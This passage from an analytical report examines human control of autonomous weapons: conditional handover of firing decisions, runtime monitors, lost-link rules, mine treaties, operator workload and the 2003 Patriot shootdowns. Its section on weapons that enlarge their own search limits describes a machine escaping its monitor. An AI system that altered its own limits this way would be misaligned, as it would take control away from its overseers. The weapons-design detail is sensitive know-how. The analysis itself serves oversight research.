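They have the better argument on defence against missiles. Nobody can deliberate about each missile in the last ten seconds, so level 1 would in effect leave the ship to be hit. But the exception is safe only if the weapon rarely mistakes anything else for a missile, and Sharkey can point to the American Patriot system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft. His evidence counts more against level 3, where a person can come to approve out of habit.

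### Air defence modes

Air defence offers the most established examples of conditional transfer. In a simple case, a Phalanx operator hands over the decision by switching the system from manual to automatic mode. The handover covers everything that meets the program's criteria for a threat until someone switches back.

Aegis, which connects the radars and missiles on American cruisers and destroyers, allows more detailed conditions. The crew describes possible threats in advance by features such as speed, height, direction and distance, and sets how the system should respond when an object matches. In some modes, operators must approve a launch. In the most automatic mode, the system launches missiles at matching objects unless someone stops it. A captain can leave that mode off until an attack seems likely, so automatic launch depends on both a declared defensive mode and a permitted target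 class.

The 2012 American directive on autonomy in weapons, which Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss, set similar conditions. It allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed bases and vehicles against attacks that were too fast or too numerous for operators to handle, but not to select people as targets.

One gun may need different levels of control for different classes of target. Phalanx can now engage boats and helicopters, which, unlike missiles, usually have people inside. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme, the crew could let the gun fire by itself at a missile but would have to approve or choose an attack on a boat. If a missile and a boat approached together, both rules would apply at once, so permission to fire by itself would have to apply to each target separately rather than to the whole gun.

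Supervisors also need to see quickly what the program is doing. Since nobody can read an explanation in two seconds, Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest a display that colours incoming objects by how closely they resemble known projectiles. An operator could then notice an object of an unusual colour and stop the gun without studying every missile.

### The last stretch of a drone's flight

Operators of many attack drones in Ukraine hand over less to the machine. The operator flies the drone by video and marks a vehicle on the screen. Software then follows the vehicle's image and steers the drone into it. This is useful because jamming often gets worse near the target and a drone flying low can lose its signal behind trees or buildings.

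If the system works as intended, the drone takes over only the steering. The operator has already identified and selected the target, so the drone is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. Amoroso and Tamburrini likewise place missiles that lock on to a target picked by the operator at the highest level of human control.

The human decision can still go out of date. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, which is long enough for a bus to stop beside the vehicle. The operator can turn the drone away if the video link still works, but cannot take back control if jamming has cut the link.

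The case is harder when the software loses track of the vehicle. Suppose the marked truck drives behind a barn and a similar truck comes out on the other side. If the software locks on to the second truck, the machine has selected a target, even though its designers may regard this as tracking. A strict scheme would let the drone resume tracking only if the interruption was very short and the object appeared where the first truck should have been. Otherwise the drone would have to break off or ask the operator again.

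The reported test near Bakhmut went much further, because once the drones reached the designated area, they chose their targets as well as steering themselves. The drone maker's account doesn't suggest that any condition would have returned the decision to a person.

### Dutch tests of human–machine teams

Published experiments on weapons that share decisions with people are hard to find, but Dutch researchers have tested similar arrangements in simulated medical and firefighting tasks. Much of this research comes from TNO, the Dutch applied research organisation that employs van Diggelen and several of his colleagues.

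Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, simulated a hospital during a pandemic with too few beds. Ambulance nurses had to send each patient to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home, and they worked with a simple program in three ways:

- The program gave advice and the nurse made every decision.
- The program made routine decisions and referred moral ones to the nurse, who could change this division.
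- The program made every decision under supervision, after the nurse had answered questions about which patients should have priority.

The program gave each patient a score based mainly on the severity of the symptoms. If two patients had the same score and only one bed was left, the second design referred both to the nurse, while the third gave the bed to whoever came first.

The nurses found the task believable. They felt in control of the team's moral behaviour when they quickly saw the consequences of a decision, but felt less control and responsibility when the consequences came much later. The same could happen with weapons that act on instructions someone gave hours earlier. The nurses also made little use of the program's explanations during the task, although they called them useful afterwards. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that time pressure or too much trust in the program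 may explain this.

*Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of task to compare results. The 21 participants, who had no medical background, each sorted 16 patients alone and then 16 more under each of the three designs, with three intensive-care beds and six ward beds. In the divided design, the participant chose which patients to assign to the program. A medical expert had judged which decisions complied with the ethical guidelines.

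Only 54 per cent of all decisions followed the guidelines, partly because there were too few beds to do so every time. Compliance was highest with the divided design, ahead of the design in which the program only gave advice. When the program decided everything, compliance was not significantly better than when people worked alone. Some participants had learned to save an intensive-care bed for a sicker patient who might arrive later, and the program could not adapt to this plan.

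Yet participants' ratings of their own control did not differ significantly between the designs. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Still, an operator's report of feeling in control is weak evidence that a transfer scheme works. Participants also reported the least moral strain when the program decided everything, which may attract tired operators to that arrangement for the wrong reason.

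In the third experiment, the machine decided which choices to refer. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, had 72 people supervise a simulated firefighting robot. The robot scored the moral sensitivity of each decision from 0 to 6, using formulas that the researchers had built from firefighters' advice and a survey. The formula for sending a firefighter in to rescue someone was:

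sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.05 × minutes until collapse − 1.91 if the temperature is below the safety limit − 0.48 if the victim is near the source of the fire

With 40 minutes left, a temperature above the limit and a victim far from the source, the score is 6.47 − 2 = 4.47. Each participant worked with two versions of the robot. The first referred decisions scoring above 3.5 to the participant, and the second only those scoring above 5, so the first would have referred this decision and the second would have made it itself. The first version referred 71 per cent of all decisions and the second 19 per cent.

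Only 53 per cent of the participants noticed the difference. Participants could take decisions back from either robot, and they did so more often when the robot explained the possible consequences of each option. Showing which factors had produced the score did not have this effect. This suggests that a weapon's screen should show the operator possible consequences, such as "the blast may reach the bus", and not only a score, such as "target match: 94 per cent".

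None of these participants was a soldier in combat, and all the programs were simple. The experiments support the general idea of dividing decisions between people and machines more strongly than they support any particular way of dividing them.

### Stretching the conditions

A common objection to conditional transfer is that the exceptions will grow. The seemingly technical change from 3.5 to 5 in the firefighting robot moved about half of all decisions from people to the machine, and many of the robot's supervisors did not notice.

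Conditions stated in words are even easier to broaden than those stated in numbers. A gun that shoots down a missile is defending its ship, but a navy could say the same of an attack on the aircraft about to launch the missile, or on the airfield where the aircraft is parked. Phalanx's target list has already grown since 1980. An armed force can also create the shortage of time that triggers the transfer of a decision to the machine, by buying faster weapons or giving one operator too many drones. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that supervision of ever faster offensive weapons would become a formality.

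Their remedy is to require international agreement on every exception, but governments have not even agreed to negotiate a treaty. Until they do, each armed force writes its own list. It can still make the exceptions harder to stretch by stating the conditions as numbers, requiring a senior commander to approve any change, and recording every transfer of a decision to the machine. Someone has to edit the condition to change "less than fifteen seconds away" to "less than thirty", and that edit can leave a record, whereas people can start to interpret "imminent threat" more broadly without changing the text.

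### When the machine judges the conditions

A more serious objection is that the machine itself may judge whether the conditions hold. If the gun's program mistakes an airliner for a missile, it wrongly concludes that it is allowed to decide and then picks the wrong target, so the condition gives no protection when people need it most.

Van der Waa and colleagues describe the same weakness in their referral design. If the program's model of moral values is inaccurate, it may keep decisions it should have referred. If its explanations are also inaccurate, the person cannot tell that it missed a referral.

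A separate check can make the gun less likely to fire on a civil aircraft. Suppose the gun's program mistakes 1 in 1,000 civil aircraft for missiles. If the same program also checks for civil aircraft, it may miss all of these mistakes. If a different sensor does the checking and misses 1 civil aircraft in 100, both systems fail for only 1 aircraft in 100,000, provided their errors are independent. The errors may not be independent if, for example, both systems rely on the aircraft's identification signal and its transmitter has failed.

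A person can sometimes judge the condition instead of the machine, as the participants did when they assigned patients to the program. At sea, the captain can check the air traffic before declaring the defensive mode. This works for conditions that change over minutes or hours, but an airliner may come into range ten seconds after a missile appears, so the machine has to check for airliners itself.

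The machine also needs a rule for missing information. Arkin's governor may permit an attack when data is missing, but a transfer scheme can use the opposite default. If the sensor that detects civil aircraft fails, the program treats the condition as unmet and the crew keeps the decision. But an enemy who blinds the sensor then also disables the automatic defence, and the crew has to stop the missile manually.

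## Detecting a crossed limit and stopping automatically

A weapon can use a position estimate, a clock and a counter to detect that it has left its area, run out of time or used up its permitted attacks, but no instrument measures whether the people in a vehicle are civilians.

| Limit | Sign that the weapon has crossed it | Can the weapon detect this? |
|---|---|---|
| Geographic boundary | Its estimated position is outside the box | Yes, within the error of the estimate |
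| Time limit | The clock has passed the end time | Yes |
| Cap on attacks | The counter has reached the cap | Yes, though a group has to share the count by radio |
| Contact with the operator | No valid message for several seconds | Yes |
| Permitted type of target | Another sensor disagrees, or far too many objects match | Sometimes |
| No attacks on civilians | Someone knows who was there | No |

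In the earlier example of the bus that had gone back to carrying residents, the drone stayed within every limit it could measure. Evidence of such a mistake has to come from elsewhere, such as an operator who sees the passengers on video or people on the ground after the strike.

Sometimes the weapon's own data can at least show that something is wrong. In the earlier truck example, the user could expect the drone to match one military truck and, on average, one civilian truck. The chance of six or more matches was only about 1 in 300. Six matches would be strong evidence of a faulty sensor or a bad estimate of the traffic, and the drone could call off the attack even though it could not tell which trucks were civilian. This works only if the drone surveys the area before attacking, because a drone that dives at the first match never finds the other five.

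### Stopping in time

An autonomous weapon has to react before it reaches a limit, because it can't stop instantly. A quadcopter that flies at 20 metres per second and can slow by 5 metres per second every second needs 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If its software checks its position every half second, it may fly another 10 metres before the software reacts. If the position estimate may also be off by 50 metres, the drone has to start braking 100 metres before the boundary.

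*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but nobody can prevent the crash. The paper therefore separates the states that break no rule from the smaller set in which the system can still avoid breaking one. An automatic stop has to begin while the system is in the smaller set, which for a diving munition means before it is too low to pull up.

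### A simple program that watches a complex one

The software that flies a modern drone or recognises its targets may be too complex for anyone to prove correct. In April 2026, a prototype American combat drone, the YFQ-42 Dark Merlin, crashed because of a fault in its new high-performance autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. A *runtime monitor* is a simple, separate program or device that checks such software while it runs and triggers a safe action when a limit is near.

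The best-known way to build one is the *Simplex architecture*, from the computer scientist Lui Sha, who calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity". He illustrates it with a system for sorting lists. A new and complicated program sorts the list, and a simple program checks the result before anyone uses it. If the check fails, a slow but proven method called BubbleSort sorts the list instead, so the list always comes out sorted, whatever errors the new program contains. Crenshaw (2008) dates Sha's paper on the idea to 2001 and describes the result as combining the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

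A vehicle or weapon cannot redo a failed action the way a program can sort a list again, so it has to switch to the backup before any damage occurs. *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on self-driving cars, explains that the designer defines a recovery region, the set of states from which the backup can always keep the system safe. The monitor switches control to the backup before the system leaves that region.

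| Part | In an F-16 with automatic ground-collision avoidance | In a radar-hunting drone (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| Main controller | The pilot | The search and attack software |
| Monitor | Compares the predicted recovery path with a terrain map | Compares position, time and attack count with the limits |
| Backup | Rolls the wings level and pulls up | Pulls up, disarms the warhead and flies to a holding area |
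| Return of control | When the aircraft will clear the ground | When a person has checked what went wrong |

Arkin's governor checks an attack when the software proposes it. A monitor keeps checking after the weapon begins its dive, so it can respond if the position estimate fails or time runs out.

The monitor has to be simple enough to verify, which limits what it can perceive. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for self-driving cars that uses laser measurements. Engineers can prove that it detects any obstacle above a certain height, which increases with distance, but it cannot tell what the obstacle is. A similar monitor in a weapon might not recognise a bus, but it could detect that something large had stopped beside the radar since the operator last checked, and break off the attack for that reason alone. Such a rule would have protected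 the bus in the radar example, but it would also cause many unnecessary aborts.

The older version of the car monitor could respond only with a full stop, which made the car overcautious. Bansal and colleagues' design first reports the broken limit to the complex software, which then proposes another action. The monitor checks this new action and imposes its own safe action only if the new one also fails the check. A drone's software might, for example, respond to a broken limit by proposing to approach the radar from a different side.

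The backup can fail too. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace an advance proof that the backup is safe. In such designs, the system takes its next step only if it has already found a safe path onward from there. Otherwise, it follows the last safe path it computed. A drone built this way would continue towards its target only while it had a checked escape route.

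### The system that pulls up for the pilot

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has the best record of any monitor of this type on a combat aircraft. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover, and during the third call the system rolled the aircraft level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

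The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now. When that path, with a safety margin, meets the ground on a digital terrain map, the recovery starts. On the F-16, the recovery is always a roll to wings level and a 5g pull. The system does not need to detect whether the pilot is unconscious, distracted or disoriented.

Flying into the ground accounts for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of ground collisions. The two counts may date from different times, but some saves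 are also disputed. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* reports that the Air Force Safety Center credits the software with three saves of F-22s, while Lockheed Martin counts only one. Counting a save requires judging what the pilot would have done without the system.

Before the system entered service, testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If the tests were independent and typical of real use, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 560, at 95 per cent confidence. The US Navy is going to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, Aviation Week reports.

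Auto GCAS's record is good evidence that a monitor can enforce a limit on position. It is weak evidence that a monitor can protect civilians, because a map can show where the ground is but can't reliably show the location of something that moves, such as a bus. Auto GCAS can also nearly always reach safety by climbing.

### False alarms and who bears the risk

The designers of Auto GCAS made doing no harm their first priority, not interfering with the pilot their second, and preventing collisions their third. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. To find out what pilots would accept, researchers in 1995 had them fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that a recovery should start less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Pilots can also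 choose a mode with smaller margins for low flying, or turn the system off.

A commander whose drones keep breaking off good attacks will also want to be able to turn the monitor off. But a pilot who turns off Auto GCAS mainly risks his own life, while a commander who turns off a weapon's monitor risks the lives of civilians, who have no say in the decision. How many interrupted attacks a commander will tolerate is therefore a poor guide to how sensitive the monitor should be, and one person alone should probably not be able to disable it.

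Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with a lift. Lift doors should reopen at the slightest sign of a person between them, because a false alarm does little harm and people can take the stairs. A drone searching for trucks is more like the lift, since it can usually try again after an unnecessary stop. If a gun defending a ship from a missile stops unnecessarily, people may die, so the gun is more like a fighter with Auto GCAS.

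An autonomous weapon should stop attacking if its monitor fails. Auto GCAS, by contrast, does not start a recovery if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because bad data might make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. The pilot then keeps flying without protection.

Designers must also decide whether an attack may resume after an automatic stop. Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) explains that in the traditional Simplex design, the backup controller keeps control permanently. A weapon that resumed automatically could switch repeatedly between attacking and aborting as jamming came and went, and it might restart an attack after the scene had changed. Requiring a person to approve each resumption avoids this, though the weapon will often have run out of fuel by then.

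### Safe actions and the harm they do

A ground robot can usually stop where it is, but a winged drone has to keep moving and carries explosives, so no fallback action is safe in every case.

| Action | What it requires | Harm it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Abort the dive | Enough height to pull up | The enemy weapon survives and may kill people |
| Loiter | Fuel and a clear patch of sky | An armed drone stays overhead until its fuel runs out |
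| Return | Fuel and a reliable position | It brings a live warhead back to its own side, or goes astray if the satellite signals are false |
| Disarm and come down | A mechanism that makes the warhead inert | The falling drone can hit someone, and its explosive remains on the ground |
| Self-destruct | An explosive charge that works on command | Blast and fragments can kill anyone nearby |

The best choice changes during the attack. While searching, the drone can circle. Hobbs and colleagues mention precomputed loiter circles as a safe state for aircraft that cannot stop. But the drone can circle only while it has fuel, so it needs another action for when fuel runs low. It might fly to an empty field that planners chose before launch, disarm itself and crash there. In the last second of a dive, disarming may be the only useful action left. The drone would still hit the bus, but without the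 explosion most of the passengers would probably survive.

Self-destruction can cause the harm that the limit is meant to prevent. If a drone blows itself up after crossing a boundary just outside a village, the villagers would have been safer if it had turned round. A weapon also needs *interlocks*, conditions that block a normally safe action. For example, Auto GCAS does not pull up during landing or aerial refuelling, and a drone should not self-destruct while soldiers are loading it.

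Two limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted area. A modular system deals with the most urgent danger first, so it may pull up and cross the boundary. An integrated system looks for a manoeuvre that respects both limits, but it costs much more and takes longer to develop. For an armed drone, somebody has to decide before launch whether it may cross the boundary to avoid crashing into a house.

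### When the radio link fails

*Lost-link behaviour* is what a weapon does when it loses contact with its operator. It can detect the loss by monitoring a *heartbeat*, a short message that the operator's equipment sends at regular intervals. The designer has to choose how many missing messages count as a lost link.

Suppose the operator's equipment sends the drone one message a second, and one in ten is lost at random. If three missing messages in a row count as a lost link, the drone will raise a false alarm about three times an hour. If the designer requires five in a row, a false alarm happens about once in 31 hours. But at 100 kilometres an hour the drone flies almost 140 metres in five seconds, which could be the last part of its dive. In practice, false alarms would be more frequent because buildings and hills often block several messages in a row. The messages also need a cryptographic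 signature, or an enemy could forge them.

When a weapon loses its link to the operator, it can hold its fire or carry on. Armies have a strong reason to let it carry on, because otherwise any enemy with a jammer can defeat it. But jamming then removes the operator's supervision and leaves only the limits set before launch. If an operator with a working video link would stop nine in ten wrong attacks in the truck example, a drone with no cap on attacks would hit an average of 0.1 civilian trucks per mission with the link and 1 without it.

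A weapon that attacks unless it receives an order to stop is especially vulnerable to jamming, which blocks the order. A safer design has each message renew the permission to attack for a few seconds. If the messages stop, the permission expires without a stop order. Neither method would have helped with the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, because it had no communication link.

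As a compromise, a weapon that loses its link could complete an attack that a person has already approved but not start another. If a person has approved an attack on one particular vehicle and the drone has tracked it without interruption, finishing the last few seconds without the link adds only a limited risk, far less than choosing a new target would. An enemy who jams the link early could still protect itself, which seems an acceptable drawback where civilians may be present. On the high seas, a navy might reasonably choose differently.

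### The mine rules of 1907 and 1996

The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 required some naval weapons to become harmless after what would now be called a lost link, a crossed boundary or a failed attack. In the text published by the U.S. State Department, drifting contact mines must become harmless "one hour at most" after the person who laid them stops controlling them. Anchored contact mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must do so when they miss.

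A one-hour limit suited a drifting mine, which would travel 3.7 kilometres in that time in a current of 2 knots. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the same distance in a little over two minutes, so it would need a much shorter time limit to stay within that distance.

The Hague Convention VIII of 1907 applies only if every country in the war is a party to it. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on the treaty's history, it has never strictly applied in any war and does not cover modern mines that a ship can set off without touching them. The article still concludes that the treaty has influenced customary law.

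The United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* of 1996 sets maximum failure rates for the self-destruct and deactivation mechanisms in some anti-personnel mines. It belongs to the same 1980 treaty under which governments are discussing autonomous weapons. The limits apply to mines that artillery or aircraft scatter and to mines that soldiers lay outside marked areas. No more than 10 per cent may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. The protocol let governments put off these requirements for older mines for up to nine years. It entered into force on 3 December 1998 and has 107 parties, according to the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*.

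*Self-destruction* destroys the weapon. *Self-neutralisation* uses a built-in mechanism to make it inoperable, while *self-deactivation* happens when an essential part, such as a battery, runs out. The 1996 figures show why a backup matters. If one mine in ten fails to self-destruct, the backup may fail in only 1 in 100 of those mines to keep the share in which both fail at 1 in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001). This assumes that the two mechanisms fail independently. A backup controlled by the same faulty clock adds almost nothing, but a backup that relies on the battery running down doesn't need a clock.

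Even in a fully compliant minefield of 10,000 scattered mines, up to 1,000 may remain unexploded after 30 days, and up to 10 may still work after 120 days. Most of the other unexploded mines may still be lying on the ground with explosive inside, and a farmer cannot tell them from the ones that still work. A manufacturer would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

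No comparable figures exist for autonomous weapons. The December 2025 rolling text of the GGE on LAWS asks governments to ensure that people can deactivate such weapons "in a timely manner and/or" that the weapons have a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. It does not define "timely" or set a permitted failure rate. Because of the "or", a drone that nobody can deactivate would meet this requirement if it had a working self-deactivation timer, however long the timer ran. Figures like those of 1996 would make it easier to test whether a weapon complies.

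### Why the machine must not change its own limits

A monitor compares the weapon's behaviour with stored limits. If the attack software can change those limits, the monitor will compare the behaviour with the new ones and find nothing wrong.

Suppose the truck-hunting drone learns that it finds more targets by searching more widely, and enlarges its search area from 4 square kilometres to 16. If the density of civilian trucks stays the same, the expected number of wrong matches rises from 1 to 4. The monitor keeps the drone inside the larger area as reliably as it would have kept it inside the original one, but the user's legal judgement covered only the original area.

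Under the rolling text, governments should ensure that the system cannot "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some participants at consultations in January 2026 objected to this wording and to AI systems that update continuously. The objection to "significantly" is sound, because if the machine enlarges its area by 5 per cent ten times, each change may look insignificant, but the final area is 63 per cent larger. As Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes it, the draft before the Group in September 2026 was stricter and included assurances that only a human can change the target and mission parameters.

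Engineers can enforce such a lock by storing the limits in memory that the attack software can read but not alter, and by giving the monitor its own copy. They also have to freeze the recognition model and its threshold for a match. If the model keeps learning in flight, the range of vehicles it accepts as a "military truck" may grow even though the setting has not changed. The lock also has to prevent software from setting the weapon's clock back, because that would extend any time limit.

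Designers could safely let the machine tighten some limits, for example by ending a search early when its sensor degrades. Loosening a limit should require a signed order from a person, and the monitor should check that order before accepting the new value. If jamming blocks the order, the old limit stays in force.

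## How a person stops or redirects an attack

An automatic monitor can enforce the limits a weapon can measure. A person has to notice any other problem, such as a bus that is carrying residents again, and order the weapon to stop.

### Approval, veto, abort and recall

A person can intervene in an attack in four ways, which differ in timing and in what happens if the person does nothing.

| Form | When the person acts | If the person does nothing | How it typically fails |
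|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Before the weapon may attack a target | No attack | The person approves out of habit |
| Veto | After the software has picked a target and started the attack | The attack goes ahead | The person is busy with something else |
| Abort | After the weapon has committed, for example during its dive | The attack goes ahead | The order arrives too late |
| Recall | At any time, for a whole group of weapons | The group carries on | Some of the weapons don't receive the order |

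Approval has an advantage over a veto because the weapon stays idle if the operator hesitates. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research showing that people attach less blame to harmful inaction than to harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. An operator who vetoes a good attack may have to explain the decision, while one who lets a bad attack through has only failed to act. The tendency to blame inaction less therefore works against civilians under a veto but protects them when an attack needs approval.

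Most Ukrainian manufacturers also say they require an operator's approval before a strike. Military Times reported in March 2026 that every Ukrainian drone company it spoke to, including Aero Center, always left the final decision to strike to an operator. Aero Center's head later described the test near Bakhmut in a way that is hard to reconcile with that report.

Redirecting a weapon can be easier or harder than stopping it, depending on where it is sent. Sending a drone to an empty field that planners chose before launch takes one command and no new legal judgment. Sending it to a different target starts a new attack, so someone has to verify that target first. An operator in a hurry should therefore have a single button for the empty field and a slower procedure for a new target.

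A recall is useful when all the weapons share a fault, such as a bad target profile. Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt's *Taming the Killer Robot* summarises the Pentagon's five principles for military AI, one of which is that people must be able to neutralise a system that shows unintended behaviour. Recalling every weapon gets harder as their number grows. If each of ten drones has a 95 per cent chance of receiving a recall order, the chance that all ten receive it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Sending the order three times cuts the chance that at least one drone misses all three messages to about 1 in 800, provided the failures are independent. Jamming breaks that assumption because it can block every message, so each drone should confirm that it received the order.

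### Fifteen seconds

The *intervention window* is the time between the moment a person could notice a problem and the last moment at which the attack can still be stopped. An intervention succeeds only if:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to transmit < intervention window

A drone that begins its attack 600 metres from a parked military truck and dives at 40 metres per second will hit the truck in 15 seconds. If it needs the last 2 seconds to pull up, a stop order has to arrive within the first 13.

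In this invented example, a bus is already approaching the truck when the dive begins, and the operator can see it on the video. The operator needs 3 seconds to notice the bus, 4 to understand that it will be inside the blast area, and 3 to decide. The delay in the video and the radio command adds 1 second, for a total of 11 seconds, so the operator saves the bus with 2 seconds to spare.

If the bus comes into view 5 seconds after the dive begins, only 8 seconds of the window remain and the order arrives too late. The operator can save the bus only if it appears in the first 2 seconds. If it appears in the other 13 seconds, the operator may see it but can't prevent the strike.

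Deciding in advance saves some of this time. If the unit's orders require an abort whenever a civilian vehicle enters the blast area, the operator doesn't have to weigh anything during the dive. Without the 3 seconds for deciding, the operator can abort in time if a bus appears up to 5 seconds into the dive. If the rule is to abort when anything large enters the picture, the operator doesn't have to identify it either, and can abort in time if it appears up to 9 seconds into the dive. As with an automatic monitor, the drawback is more unnecessary aborts.

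Starting the dive further away also lengthens the window, but it gives traffic more time to change. A slower dive has the same drawback and makes the drone easier to shoot down. It is probably more useful to have the operator check the roads around the target just before commitment, while stopping is still easy.

These times are also averages, so an operator who needs 11 seconds on a good day may need 16 at the end of a night shift. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) note in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* that drone pilots suffer fatigue, emotional distress and mental overload even though they sit far from the fighting, and that these slow their reactions and cause errors.

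### One operator and twenty drones

An operator who supervises several weapons may be looking at the wrong one when a problem appears. A rough measure of the load is:

workload = weapons × queries per minute × minutes per query

Suppose 20 drones each send the operator a query once every ten minutes, and each query takes 45 seconds to answer. That creates 20 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 1.5 minutes of work every minute, which is more than one operator can do.

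On paper, one person could handle 13 drones, with a workload just under 1. But questions don't arrive at regular intervals, and a queue forms whenever several come at once. If they arrive at random and each takes exactly 45 seconds, standard queueing theory gives these average waits:

| Drones | Workload | Average wait before the operator turns to a question |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3 | 10 seconds |
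| 10 | 0.75 | 68 seconds |
| 13 | 0.975 | Almost 15 minutes |
| 20 | 1.5 | Keeps growing |

If the drones need approval to attack, a queue of requests delays attacks and some targets escape. If they attack unless someone vetoes it, a queue means that some attacks go ahead before anyone has looked at them. Even with a single drone, the operator in this example could not veto an attack during the dive, because an answer takes 45 seconds and the dive takes 15. The drone therefore has to send its request before it commits to the attack.

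A commander who wants to keep all 20 drones can cut the time per answer. At 15 seconds, the workload falls to 0.5 and the queue nearly disappears. A person still approves every attack, but has only a third as much time to find a reason to refuse.

American targeting has also sped up. Before 2026, according to Kahn and colleagues, twenty people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. They used the Maven Smart System, a program that combines intelligence and suggests targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. If each target had needed 45 minutes of review that day, the work would have required about 31 reviewers working around the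 clock. Analysts had examined many of the sites before the war, so the actual workload that day was probably smaller, but an earlier review can go out of date.

Time per target is only one of the settings that matter. Shoker and Dorsey cite reports of Israeli soldiers validating AI-generated targets within seconds, but Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong. They attribute the controversial use of the Israeli system to the confidence level that commanders had agreed to accept. A longer review would not correct a confidence threshold that was too low.

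### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot air-defence missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen, and people were involved in both launches.

The better documented case involves a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March. The Tornado had just begun to descend towards the airfield, and its flight path met the Patriot computer's stored criteria for *anti-radiation missiles*, which home in on radars such as the Patriot's own. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft an electronic Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) challenge but received no reply. The crew fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

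The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the ministry. FlightGlobal reports less than a minute and describes the operators as newly trained. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes between the computer's classification and the destruction of the aircraft, a period that includes the missile's flight.

One minute is four times as long as the dive in the drone example, but the crew still made the wrong choice. They had little to check the symbol against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. The codes for one of the IFF modes that all coalition aircraft used had not been loaded. The Tornado's IFF also had a fault, most likely a power failure, that the aircrew didn't know about.

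The American investigation concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It blamed the misidentification on the failed IFF. The British board of inquiry agreed that the IFF had failed but also found several other causes. It concluded that the computer's criteria were too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than the known threat from Iraq. It also criticised the rules of engagement, the planning of air routes, and the crew's training to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

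The British account is more useful for anyone designing human control, because it explains why a competent crew approved the shot. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado once its flight path changed. But waiting would have meant ignoring their training while a missile seemed to be seconds from killing them.

Less is publicly established about the second case. According to The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), reprinted in the AI Incident Database, a Patriot system misclassified a US Navy aircraft, and the pilot died after someone approved the launch. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) trace both accidents to both human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

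### Experiments on automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as the Patriot crew did. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the machine has raised no alarm.

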